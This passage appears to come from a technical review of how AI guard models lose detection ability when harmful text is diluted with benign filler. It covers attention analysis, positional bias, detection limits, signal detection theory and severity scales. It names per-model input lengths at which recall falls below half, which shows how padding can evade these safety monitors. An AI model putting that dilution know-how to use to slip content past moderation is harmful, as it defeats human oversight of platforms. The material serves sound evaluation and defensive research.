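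The last figure is odd, since the guard models flagged nearly a quarter of the items with no harmful passage in view. The experiment included no benign items, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the same changes would cause. The 47.8% baseline is also higher than the main results would suggest, since the same six models averaged about 40% recall there at 16,384 words and 29% at 32,768. The two experiments may have scored the verdicts differently, in which case the change within this experiment is more reliable than the absolute figures.

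The second intervention changed the attention weights instead of the text. For each head, Chen and colleagues divided the attention per token on the passage by the attention per token on the filler. They ranked the heads by this ratio at each length and selected the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers. In the selected heads, the researchers multiplied the decision token's attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1 again.

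Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change in an equal number of random heads lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The steady increase and the lack of gain from random heads are good evidence that attention in the selected heads affects the verdict.

The gain is small next to the 22 points from hiding the filler, which isn't surprising. If a head gives 3% of its attention to the passage, multiplying that by 8 and rescaling brings it to only about 20%. The intervention also changed only one token's attention, in 5% of the heads. Filler can still affect the other heads and the tokens that process the passage before the decision token attends to them. The experiment shows that lost attention is one cause of missed detections, but it can't account for the whole loss.

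Chen and colleagues compared each guard model with the general-purpose model it came from and found that mostly the same attention heads favoured the harmful passage in both. At 32,768 words, the strongest heads in the guard models gave the passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the strongest heads in the originals. Safety training seems to have strengthened an existing ability to find relevant text, but not enough to keep detection steady on long inputs.

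### A different explanation, based on position

The softmax example has no term for position, so it predicts the same attention for a passage at the start, middle or end, but in Chen and colleagues' test, recall depended heavily on position. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue that position is central to why guard models fail. In their account, guard models that read from left to right have a positional bias that comes from causal attention, the rule that each token can draw only on earlier tokens.

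Their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, avoids that rule. It uses a masked diffusion language model, a kind of model that learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. To classify a prompt, the system hides about 15% of its tokens and measures how probable the original tokens are if the prompt carries the label "unsafe", and again if it carries the label "safe". It repeats this with three random selections of tokens and averages the results. The score is:

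score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means that the "unsafe" label explains the text better, and LLaDA-Guard flags it.

To test for positional bias, the researchers placed the decisive harmful cue first, in the middle or last, and added increasing amounts of filler. LLaDA-Guard stayed close to its best F1 score wherever the cue appeared. Several left-to-right guard models got much worse when the cue came early in a longer text. Moving the cue within a text of a given length doesn't change how much of the text is harmful, so that proportion alone can't explain the difference between positions.

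However, the results are hard to compare with recall figures because the paper plots each model's F1 as a fraction of that model's own peak. A flat curve therefore shows that a model performs consistently, but the model could still be inaccurate.

In a second test, Lek and colleagues revealed prompts from left to right in steps of 10% and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each step. The prompts came from XSTest, a dataset that includes many safe requests that sound dangerous. The left-to-right guard models often jumped from a low probability to near certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's probability rose more gradually. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" reversed a verdict.

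This test shows that short fragments can dominate a verdict, but it has little to do with dilution. XSTest prompts average only about eight words, so each step adds roughly one word and the prompts contain hardly any filler. A sudden jump isn't always a mistake. After "how do I kill a", the next word may show whether the question is about a person or a computer process, so a good classifier should react strongly to it.

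### Is left-to-right reading to blame?

Theory doesn't clearly support the claim that left-to-right reading makes early cues harder to detect. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal attention in deep networks favours earlier tokens, and position encoding partly offsets this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) derive an often U-shaped pattern, in which tokens at the start and end have more influence than those in the middle. This pattern fits most of Chen and colleagues' results for prompts better than it fits a particular weakness at detecting early cues.

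The two sets of experiments used different filler and guard models, which may explain why their results for early text differ. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the favoured position changed with length and task. It also notes that accuracy tests do not separate a model's own positional bias from the effects of length and task difficulty.

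Position still matters when a model reads in both directions. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) tested LLaDA-8B, which belongs to the model family LLaDA-Guard is based on. They gave it 10 examples of a simple word task, such as choosing the adjective, mixed with 40 examples of an irrelevant number task. Accuracy was highest when the relevant examples came just before the question and fell steadily as they moved further away. When the researchers moved the question, the best place for the examples moved with it, which showed that the model relied most on text near the token it had to fill in.

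LLaDA-Guard may avoid this problem because it hides tokens throughout the text, so some are likely to be in or near the harmful passage wherever it is. If so, the steady results come from scoring every part of the text, not from reading in both directions. Lek and colleagues tested a version with the same weights that predicts only a verdict token, and its F1 was about 4 points lower on standard benchmarks. They report no position test for that version, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

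Benign text can also dilute a score that covers every token. LLaDA-Guard's score estimates a sum over all the tokens in the text, and a sum is positive exactly when the average is, so the calculation for the averaging probe applies here too. If filler tokens are even slightly more probable under the "safe" label, enough of them will outweigh any harmful passage. For example, if 100 harmful tokens each add 4 to the score and each filler token subtracts 0.01, the score reaches zero at 40,000 filler tokens. If each filler token subtracts 0.1, the score reaches zero at 4,000.

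Lek and colleagues' test is a favourable case because its uninformative filler should have little effect on the score. Piskorz and colleagues also report that the original LLaDA model was trained on texts of at most 4,096 tokens, and there is no reason to assume that the steady results would extend to the 32,768-word items in Chen and colleagues' test.

### How position and dilution combine

The two explanations are compatible, because a raw attention score can depend on both what a token says and where it is. Suppose that the gap between harmful and filler tokens is 3 when the passage is in the middle, and that a place near the start or end adds 1.5. For a passage of 50 tokens, the softmax formula gives:

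| Tokens in the item | Attention mass, middle | Attention mass, start or end |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69% | 91% |
| 8,000 | 11% | 36% |
| 32,000 | 3% | 12% |

A passage at the start or end has the same advantage in every row, but that advantage matters much more in long items. The passage gets most of the attention anywhere in a 500-token item. In a 32,000-token item, it gets four times as much attention at the start or end as in the middle, which could decide whether the guard model flags it.

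This explanation fits the widening gap in recall that Chen and colleagues found between passages at the ends and in the middle of prompts of up to 16,384 words. It doesn't explain the drop in recall for passages at the very end at 32,768 words. Their attention figures are broken down by length but not by position, so they can't show whether passages near the start and end have higher raw scores.

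## How can the smallest detectable amount be measured?

In analytical chemistry, a detection limit is the smallest amount of a substance that can be reliably found in a sample. The equivalent for a classifier would be the smallest harmful passage it can reliably find. A platform can't work that out just from knowing that average recall fell from 76% to 25% as filler was added. Moderation studies don't necessarily use the chemists' term. Chen and colleagues, for instance, report recall at set lengths instead.

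### Critical level and detection limit

Chemists once disagreed about how to define a detection limit. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a 1968 paper by Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the institute. He applied eight common definitions to the same measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source, and the largest limit was nearly 1,000 times the smallest.

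Currie distinguished two numbers that chemists had often confused. An instrument gives some reading even for a blank, a sample containing none of the substance, and this reading varies from one blank to the next. The critical level is the reading above which the chemist reports that the substance is present. The detection limit is the true amount that will usually produce a reading above the critical level. Chemists use the critical level to interpret a result and the detection limit to decide beforehand whether a method is good enough.

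Suppose the chemist subtracts the average blank from every reading, and the remaining variation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only 5% of blanks then read above 1.645σ, so a critical level of 1.645σ gives 5% false alarms. A sample whose true amount is exactly 1.645σ would read below that level half the time. To bring misses down to 5%, the true amount has to be another 1.645σ higher:

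L_D = L_C + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

L_C is the critical level and L_D is the detection limit, both in units of the reading. Dividing L_D by the increase in the reading per unit of substance gives the smallest detectable amount.

*Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities* (Currie, 1995) sets out the assumptions behind the limit of 3.29σ. The readings must be normally distributed, with a known spread that is the same for blanks and for samples near the limit. Both error rates must be 5%, and the average blank must be known precisely. If the chemist instead measures one blank alongside each sample, the uncertainty of that blank raises the limit to 4.65σ. Estimating the spread from only five blanks raises the limit from 3.29σ to about 4.07σ.

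Currie also warns against an older rule that used three standard deviations as both the critical level and the detection limit. This rule gives a false-alarm rate of only about 0.15%, but it misses half of the samples that contain an amount equal to the detection limit.

### Benign items as blanks

For a classifier, benign items are the blanks, the score is the reading and the threshold is the critical level. To allow 5% false alarms, a tester sets the threshold at the score that 5% of benign items exceed. The detection limit is the smallest amount of harmful text at which, say, 95% of harmful items score above that threshold.

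For example, the averaging probe described earlier has an average score of 6s − 2 at a harmful share of s. Suppose benign items of 10,000 tokens score −2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 because of differences in topic. The threshold for 5% false alarms is then about −1.84. The detection limit is the share at which 6s equals 3.29 × 0.1, which is 5.5%, or about 550 harmful tokens. Allowing only 1% false alarms would raise the limit to 6.6%.

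Equal spread is a doubtful assumption for text. A chemist looks for the same substance in every sample, but harmful passages vary, and a classifier will detect some much more easily than others. If the scores of items near the limit had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the limit in the example would double to about 11%.

The choice of benign items matters just as much. Currie says the most serious pitfall is neglecting the size and variability of the blank (here, the scores of benign items), which can make the detection limit look far too low. Encyclopedia articles probably vary less in score than forum threads, where people joke about killing each other, so a threshold that gives 5% false alarms on encyclopedia articles could give many more on a forum. The benign items should also be as long as the harmful ones, since adding filler changes the false alarm rate.

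Many guard models return only a verdict, so the tester can't set the threshold. Currie describes instruments with the same problem, whose hardware or software discards signals below a built-in level. The chemist may not know the false alarm rate at that level, and the level can be so high that the instrument misses amounts it could otherwise detect. Such instruments and guard models still have detection limits, but the tester has to measure the false alarm rate and report it with the limit.

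The tester also doesn't have to assume a normal distribution. Currie describes a method in which the tester measures how often a test misses at several known amounts, then interpolates to find the amount it misses 5% of the time. This method assumes only that misses become rarer as the amount grows. It requires many samples, which is a drawback for chemists, but someone testing a classifier can generate thousands of diluted items with a short program.

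### Fitting a detection curve

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has a standard method for this kind of interpolation. Researchers show people stimuli of different strengths, such as faint lights, and fit a curve to the fraction they detect. For a classifier, the curve gives recall at an amount x:

recall(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x)

F rises from 0 to 1 as the amount increases, and is usually a logistic or cumulative normal curve. It has a midpoint, where F is 0.5, and a slope. The floor γ is the detection rate when there is nothing to detect. In *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, γ is how often people reported seeing a light of zero intensity. For a classifier, γ is the false alarm rate. The ceiling is 1 − λ, where λ is the fraction of items the observer misses however strong the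 stimulus is.

Suppose a classifier has a floor of 5%, a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint at a harmful share of 2%, and that F is logistic in the logarithm of the share:

F(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−b · log₂(x / 2%))]

With a slope b of 1, the curve gives these values:

| Harmful share | F | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.12 | 15% |
| 2% | 0.50 | 48% |
| 8% | 0.88 | 80% |
| 32% | 0.98 | 88% |

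The detection limit for 80% recall is a share of about 8%. If b were 2, the limit would be about 4%, although the midpoint would still be 2%. There is no detection limit for 95% recall, because recall cannot exceed 90%.

Assuming a ceiling of 100% can badly distort the fit. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give an example with six blocks of about 50 trials each. The observer answers every trial at the strongest stimulus correctly except the last, when a blink causes an error. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, that error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the ceiling can vary, the slope barely changes, to 1.062.

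Wichmann and Hill limit λ, the rate of careless errors, to 6%, because they think a person who exceeds that rate needs to be encouraged or replaced. That limit is far too low for guard models, which missed about 15% of the 256-word items in LongGuard's repeated-passage control, even though those items contained no filler.

These misses also differ from blinks because Chen and colleagues ran the guard models without randomness, so a model that misses an item once will miss it every time. The model may not recognise that type of harm, or the label may be debatable. A tester who only wants to know the effect of filler can use just the passages that the classifier flags undiluted, which sets the ceiling at 100%. The result then applies only to those passages, so the tester should also report how many undiluted passages the classifier missed.

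Finding the ceiling requires some very easy items. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* defines the ceiling as the level that the curve approaches, because errors on the easiest stimuli in an experiment may only mean that those stimuli were not easy enough. Even the shortest diluted items in LongGuard may not be easy enough, since a 100-word passage makes up only 39% of a 256-word item.

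### Share and number need separate axes

Chemists can state a detection limit as a mass or as a concentration. For text, the equivalents are the number of harmful words and their share of the text, and which one matters depends on the classifier. The averaging probe responds only to the share, so its limit is the same percentage at every text length if the spread of benign scores stays constant. One listed word triggers a keyword list in a text of any length, so only the number matters. A guard model could fall anywhere between the two.

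A tester can find the smallest detectable amount by varying the number of harmful words and the total length of the text separately. The table gives the share of harmful words for each combination in a small test of this kind.

| Harmful words | 1,000-word item | 4,000-word item | 16,000-word item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 160 | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| 640 | 64% | 16% | 4% |

Each row keeps the harmful text the same and adds filler, while each column keeps the length the same and replaces filler with harmful text. The three 4% cells keep the harmful share the same as the item gets longer.

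The detection limit is then a set of numbers, one for each item length. If the smallest reliably detected passage is 40 words at every length, detection depends on the number of harmful words. If the passage grows in proportion to item length, from 40 words to 160 and then 640, detection depends on the share of the item that is harmful. An intermediate result, such as 40, 80 and 160 words, would mean that longer items need more harmful words, but a smaller share of them, to be detected. Intensity would have to be varied separately, on its own scale.

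### An example with published data

LongGuard's recall figures allow a rough estimate of the length at which each guard model starts to miss more than half of the harmful items. The same estimate can't be made for 95% recall, because none of the 15 configurations reached that level even at 256 words.

WildGuard's recall was 76.3% at 1,024 words and 13.7% at 4,096. The 50% mark is 42% of the way down from the first figure to the second. On a logarithmic scale of length, 42% of the way from 1,024 to 4,096 is 1,024 × 4^0.42, or about 1,800 words. The same calculation for other configurations gives:

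| Guard model | Length at which recall falls to 50% | False alarm rate at 256 words |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | Already below 50% at 256 words | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (loose) | About 540 words | 4% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | About 560 words | 8% |
| WildGuard-7B | About 1,800 words | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | About 22,000 words | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | Still above 50% at 32,768 words | 19% |

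ShieldGemma has no 50% limit within the tested range. It might have one for shorter items, or it might never reach 50%. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's limit, if it has one, is beyond the longest items tested, so the data give only a lower bound.

These lengths are not yet detection limits, because the harmful passages vary in length and so do not add up to a fixed amount of harmful text. At 1,800 words, a 100-word passage is 5.6% of the item and a 20-word passage is 1.1%. Interpolation also assumes that recall declines steadily between the two measured lengths, but WildGuard's recall could have dropped suddenly anywhere between 1,024 and 4,096 words.

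The varying false alarm rates are a bigger problem. The strict and loose readings of Qwen3Guard use the same outputs from the same model, but recall reaches 50% at a length about 40 times greater under the strict reading. Comparing guard models by these lengths would therefore partly measure how readily each one flags text. WildGuard's false alarm rate also rose from 13% to 34% between 1,024 and 4,096 words. Chen and colleagues attribute such increases to unusable outputs, so formatting failures may also account for some of WildGuard's lost recall.

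Measuring a proper detection limit would require the score of every item, harmful and benign. The tester could then choose a threshold for each length that flags 5% of the benign items of that length. A platform could do the same, since it knows an item's length before classifying it. If the platform uses one threshold for all lengths, the tester should too, and the limits will be different.

### Lost signal or a stricter verdict?

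Qwen3Guard's two readings made it possible to separate lost signal from a general shift towards "safe". Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate the same split for guard models with only one setting. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) already applies the theory to language models' refusals of safe and unsafe requests, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses it to study when models act.

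The theory treats a verdict as the result of comparing a score with a threshold. In its simplest form, benign and harmful items both have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ (d-prime). The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the averages. With H for recall, FA for the false alarm rate and z for the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations:

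d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means better separation, and a higher c means the classifier is less likely to flag anything. LlamaGuard3 is a convenient example because all its outputs on the longest items were readable.

| LlamaGuard3-8B | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| False alarm rate | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| d′ | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| c | 0.50 | 1.58 |

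Both numbers got worse. The fall in d′ means the chance of a random harmful item scoring above a random benign one dropped from about 90% to 77%. Verdicts shifted towards "safe", as the lower false alarm rate also shows.

Lowering LlamaGuard3's threshold on the longest items until false alarms returned to 7.9% would raise its recall there to about 36%. So roughly 30 of the 52 points of lost recall come from lost signal, and the other 21 or so come from the shift towards answering "safe".

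The rise in c overstates the shift in threshold. When harmful items score lower, the halfway point between harmful and benign scores also moves down, so c increases even if the threshold and the benign scores stay the same. This accounts for about 0.39 of the 1.08 rise. The remaining 0.69 comes from benign items scoring further below the threshold than before.

Currie's formula is based on the same model. A recall of 95% with 5% false alarms corresponds to a d′ of 1.645 + 1.645, or 3.29. At 256 words, the highest d′ among the 15 configurations is about 2.2. If the model's assumptions hold, none of these guard models could achieve both rates at any threshold, even on the shortest items.

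### How far to trust d′

The assumption of equal spread often fails. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting a version of the theory that lets the two distributions have different spreads. This requires results at more than one threshold, and Qwen3Guard's strict and loose readings provide results at two.

If benign and harmful scores had equal spreads, d′ would be the same at any threshold. At 256 words, it is 2.19 under the strict reading and 1.96 under the loose one. The two pairs of rates imply that the spread of benign scores is about 1.3 times that of harmful scores, and the ratio is almost the same at 32,768 words. The fit can't be checked because the ratio is estimated from only two points. The conclusion about lost signal doesn't depend on the ratio, since d′ falls by similar amounts between the shortest and longest items under both readings, 0.95 under the strict one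 and 0.92 under the loose one.

The data include only one setting for LlamaGuard3, so the same check isn't possible for it. Its figures also combine prompts with responses and many types of harm, so a single d′ is only a rough summary if filler affects some of these much more than others. Unusable outputs are a separate problem, because they don't come from comparing a score with a threshold. At 32,768 words, 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unusable, so a d′ calculated at that length would mean very little.

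The formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* uses a log-linear correction, which adds half an item to each count of flagged items and one item to each total. For ShieldGemma, which flagged nothing at 32,768 words, the corrected d′ is about −0.1. That value comes entirely from the correction and the unequal numbers of harmful and benign items. The scores of a classifier that flags nothing might still separate harmful from benign items, but it's impossible to tell from its verdicts alone.

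### How many items does a test need?

A classifier that catches 19 out of 20 harmful items has an observed recall of 95%, but its true recall could easily be 85%. To claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, a tester needs a result that would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if recall were any lower. A classifier with a true recall of exactly 95% would catch all of n independent items with probability 0.95^n, which is 5.1% for 58 items and 4.8% for 59. The tester therefore needs at least 59 items if the classifier misses none, 93 if it misses one, and 124 if it misses two.

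Even a good classifier will often fail such a small test. A classifier with a true recall of 97% has only a 17% chance of catching all 59 items. A tester would need roughly 600 harmful items to have about an 80% chance of confirming that its recall is above 95%. A tester who wants a limit for each length and number of harmful words would need that many items for every combination near the limit, unless they fit a curve that pools data across combinations.

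Confirming a false alarm rate below 5% takes at least 59 benign items with no false alarms, and confirming a rate below 1% takes at least 299. These must be different items from the ones the tester used to set the threshold. If the tester sets the threshold so that 5% of a set of benign items exceed it, the false alarm rate on that set will be 5%, however small or unusual the set is.

These calculations assume independent items, but diluted test items often aren't independent, because it is easy to put one passage into many texts. LongGuard has about 2,200 harmful items at each length. If these were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points when recall is near 50%. But each passage appears twice, with different filler. If a guard model nearly always gives both versions the same verdict, the effective number of items is closer to 1,100 and the margin is about 3 points.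 PolyGuard's measured recall at 32,768 words is 50.3%, so its true recall could be on either side of 50%.

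## Can classifiers detect harm that is mild?

A tester can also define a detection limit for intensity, which is the mildest harm that a classifier reliably flags. Harmful words are easy to count, but intensity has no natural unit, so the tester first needs a scale. The few tests that include mild cases suggest that classifiers miss them far more often than severe ones. People also disagree more about whether mild cases are harmful at all, which makes the misses harder to interpret.

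### Probability is not severity

A classifier's score usually estimates the probability that an item is harmful, not how severe the harm is. A good classifier might give "You're an idiot" 0.98, because it is plainly an insult. It might give the forum reply about the back door that never locks only 0.40, because the reply could be innocent, even though it is the more serious message.

If annotators label both a rude remark and a death threat "harmful", training pushes both scores towards 1 and does not teach the classifier to score the death threat higher. Scores still often rise with severity, but only indirectly, because severe harm tends to be more obvious.

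To decide what to act on, a platform needs both the probability and the severity. If p is the probability of harm, flagging an item makes sense when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a false alarm does 5 units of harm, missing a mild insult does 1 and missing a serious threat does 100. Flagging a message with an 80% chance of being an insult does more expected harm than ignoring it (1.0 against 0.8), but flagging one with a 20% chance of being a threat does less (4 against 20). A single probability threshold can't get both decisions right, since any threshold low enough to flag the possible threat also flags the likely insult.

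### Ordered levels

The simplest scale of intensity is a set of ordered levels. Hive, a company that sells moderation software, uses levels from 0 to 3 for sexual content, hate and violence. Hive's *Text Moderation* documentation defines the levels for violence roughly as follows (the examples here are invented):

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Direct, realistic threats of serious injury | "I'll break your arms on Friday" |
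| 2 | Encouraging or wishing for serious violence | "Someone should break his arms" |
| 1 | Minor threats, jokes, news reports, condemnation of violence | "Police say the man shot two people" |
| 0 | No violent content | "See you at the match" |

The original forum threat would be level 3, and the threat to let down the woman's tyres would probably be level 1. The levels depend on the speaker's commitment as well as the threat's intensity, so "I might kill him" is only level 2, while a direct threat to break someone's arm is level 3.

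Level 1 also contains a lot of content that isn't harmful. For hate, it includes statements that denounce slurs or defend a group against stereotypes, so a tester who treated level 1 as "mild hate" would mislabel these statements. For spam and a few other categories, Hive uses only levels 0 and 3, and level 3 means only that the content is present.

Some guard models give a severity level as well as a verdict of safe or unsafe. *BingoGuard* (2025) describes one trained to choose a level from 0 to 4. Its test set has 988 items at levels 1 to 4, but only 128 of them are at level 1. A recall near 50% on those 128 items would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

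Severity levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. The step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than from 2 to 3, so an average level means little. The levels also depend on who assigns them, because a strict annotator may choose 2 where a lenient one chooses 1.

### A continuous scale for hate speech

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, tried to solve both problems. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and more than 11,000 annotators in the United States rated them on ten components of hate speech. The researchers began with eight theoretical levels, from −2 (supportive) through 0 (neutral) to 5 (calls for genocide). Levels 1 to 4 cover bias, hostility, dehumanisation and violence.

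They then turned the ratings into a continuous score with a Rasch model, a method that can separate a student's ability from the difficulty of an exam and the strictness of the examiner. For each comment, component and annotator, the model is:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that the annotator chooses label k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the label just below. The comment's hate speech score is θ. The component's difficulty, δ, is high if only extreme comments get high labels on it. The annotator's tendency, α, is higher for people who are less likely to give high labels. The last term, τ_k, is the difficulty of moving from label k−1 to label k.

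In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a component measures how insulting a comment is, with labels 0 (not at all), 1 (somewhat) and 2 (very). A mildly hostile comment has θ = 1, and the component has δ = 0.5, τ_1 = −1 and τ_2 = 1. A strict annotator, who is quick to see an insult, has α = −1, and a lenient one has α = 1.

For the strict annotator, the log odds of label 1 over label 0 are 1 − 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5. The log odds of label 2 over label 1 are 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5. Labels 0, 1 and 2 therefore have relative weights of 1, e^2.5 and e^3, or 1, 12.2 and 20.1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the first row of the table. The last two rows show the same calculation for a much more hateful comment.

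| Comment | Annotator | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (θ = 1) | Strict | 3% | 37% | 60% |
| Mild (θ = 1) | Lenient | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Severe (θ = 5.5) | Strict | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Severe (θ = 5.5) | Lenient | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The model estimates a comment's score from its labels. A comment whose only label is a 1 most likely has a score of −0.5 if the strict annotator gave the label and 1.5 if the lenient one did. To learn how strict each annotator was, Kennedy and colleagues had everyone rate 26 comments, including six from a reference set.

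The table also suggests why annotators disagree more about mild harm. The two annotators nearly always agree about the severe comment but often label the mild one differently, even though each applies their own standards consistently. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the scale can work even when annotators disagree, as long as each is consistent.

The scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six bands of comments but not all eight theoretical levels. The model also corrects for each annotator with a single α, so it can't represent someone who is strict about insults to one religion and lenient about insults to another.

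Kennedy and colleagues' scale can also be used to check roughly whether a classifier's ordinary scores measure severity. The toxicity score from Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes moderation tools, had a correlation of 0.66 with the hate speech scale, and Jigsaw's identity attack score had a correlation of 0.42. Models that the researchers trained to predict the scale reached about 0.84. The difference between probability and severity may not explain the whole gap, because Jigsaw's classifiers also had different training data and toxicity is a broader idea than hate. But the low correlation for identity attacks makes sense if neutral, opposing and supportive comments all score close to zero, since the scale places them at different points.

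### Borderline prompts in BELLS

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, introduced BELLS, a benchmark for systems that screen prompts to chatbots. BELLS has three harm levels: benign, borderline and harmful. According to the team's own summary of the paper, the dataset contains 990 plainly worded prompts, 330 at each level. It also includes over 5,000 versions that use jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a harmful request past a system's safeguards.

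The overall BELLS score excludes borderline prompts because they are "not undoubtedly harmful", so a system's rank doesn't depend on how it treats them. Half of the score depends on false alarms on benign prompts, a quarter on recall for plain harmful prompts and a quarter on recall for harmful prompts with jailbreaks.

A prompt may be borderline because the user's purpose is in doubt rather than because the harm is mild. A question about toxic chemicals, for example, may have an unclear purpose, but the harm would be grave if the purpose were bad. Some specialised systems did poorly even on the harmful level. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which mainly screen for attacks on the chatbot, caught none of the plain prompts in some highly dangerous categories.

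The team ran these tests in early 2025, so the results don't describe current systems. *BELLS-O* (2026) covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gives a 95% interval for each rate.

### Mild harm in generated images

The clearest figures on mild harm come from images, not text. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) used a language model to rewrite news captions as harmful prompts, then gave the original and rewritten captions to five image generators. Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images as safe, mild, moderate or extreme for each of five kinds of harm, with at least four ratings per image.

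An image was mild if its link to the harm required interpretation, moderate if the harm was clearly present, and extreme if it was graphic and very likely to distress a viewer. Mild images were therefore both less explicit and less intense, so either difference could explain low recall on them.

The researchers ran three moderation systems on the images: OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma. They reported precision and recall in two ways, first counting mild images as unsafe and then counting them as safe. Comparing the two sets of figures shows roughly how often each system flagged mild images.

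| Harm and system | Moderate or extreme images flagged | Mild images flagged | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, OpenAI | 78% | 17% | 2.5% |
| Violence, Rekognition | 73% | 15% | 2.2% |
| Violence, ShieldGemma | 41% | 20% | 13% |
| Sexual content, OpenAI | 44% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Sexual content, Rekognition | 81% | 48% | 5% |

OpenAI's service missed about five in six mild violent images and nearly all the mild sexual ones. Rekognition caught almost half of the mild sexual images, but it also raised many more false alarms. These rates come from only about 80 mild violent images and 60 mild sexual ones, but the gap in detection rates between mild and more severe images is too large to be due to chance.

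All the systems used a fixed threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would catch more mild images, but it is unclear how many false alarms it would add. With mild images counted as unsafe, OpenAI's AUC for violence was 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of scoring a random unsafe image above a random safe one. But more than four-fifths of those unsafe images were moderate or extreme, so the AUC is a poor measure of how well the scores separate mild images from safe ones.

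### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen3Guard can label text "controversial", a category between safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses this label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or may be judged differently under different applications' policies. Hardly any of the training data had the label at first, so the team split the data into two halves and trained a strict model and a loose model on each, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and items that the two models labelled differently became "controversial".

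The team calls the three labels severity levels, but this method finds items close to the line between safe and unsafe. An item may be close to that line because it is mild or because its meaning is unclear.

Chen and colleagues' results on long items show how uncertainty can produce the middle label, "controversial". At 256 words, the 8-billion-parameter model's recall was 87.9% when "controversial" counted as unsafe (the strict reading) and 56.5% when it did not (the loose reading), so about 36% of the harmful items caught under the strict reading had the middle label. At 32,768 words, 69% did. The harmful passages came from the same benchmarks at both lengths, so the increase was probably due to the extra filler, not milder harm.

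The strict reading also flags more benign items, 15.3% of them at 256 words against 3.6%. If a platform received 10,000 items of that length and 100 of them were harmful, these rates would give:

| Reading | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 57 | 358 |
| Strict | 88 | 1,510 |

The strict reading finds about 31 more harmful items and wrongly flags about 1,150 more benign ones, or roughly 37 extra false alarms for each extra detection. If half of the items were harmful, it would add more detections than false alarms.

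The strict reading scores higher on some benchmarks and the loose reading on others. On the Aegis prompts, the strict reading has an F1 score of 91.4 and the loose one 76.0, while on ToxicChat the strict reading has 68.9 and the loose one 82.8. Qwen3Guard's reported average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks uses whichever reading did better on each. With either reading used throughout, the average is about 86, close to WildGuard's 85.8 and slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. Part of Qwen3Guard's lead on these prompts therefore comes from choosing the reading after seeing the results.

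*OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper on a competing system, criticises the two settings as too rigid because an operator can't choose a different sensitivity for each type of harm. It also claims that the operator can't adjust a threshold because Qwen3Guard outputs text. That objection is weaker, since the model is public and anyone who runs it can read the logits behind its labels.

### Should classifiers flag mild harm?

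Part of the case for flagging more comes from the BELLS team, which argues that in safety-critical settings a missed harmful item is much riskier than an occasional false alarm. This argument is strongest for serious harm, because a miss does less damage as the harm gets milder, while wrongly removing someone's post does about the same damage whatever the classifier suspected.

Mild content can have serious consequences. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found suggestive images resembling real people that none of the three systems flagged. Some were not fully explicit but could still damage a person's reputation. The harm also depends on the audience. Hive notes that most adults would probably consider its level 1 sexual content benign, though it may be unsuitable for children. A children's game and a dating app could reasonably treat the same message differently.

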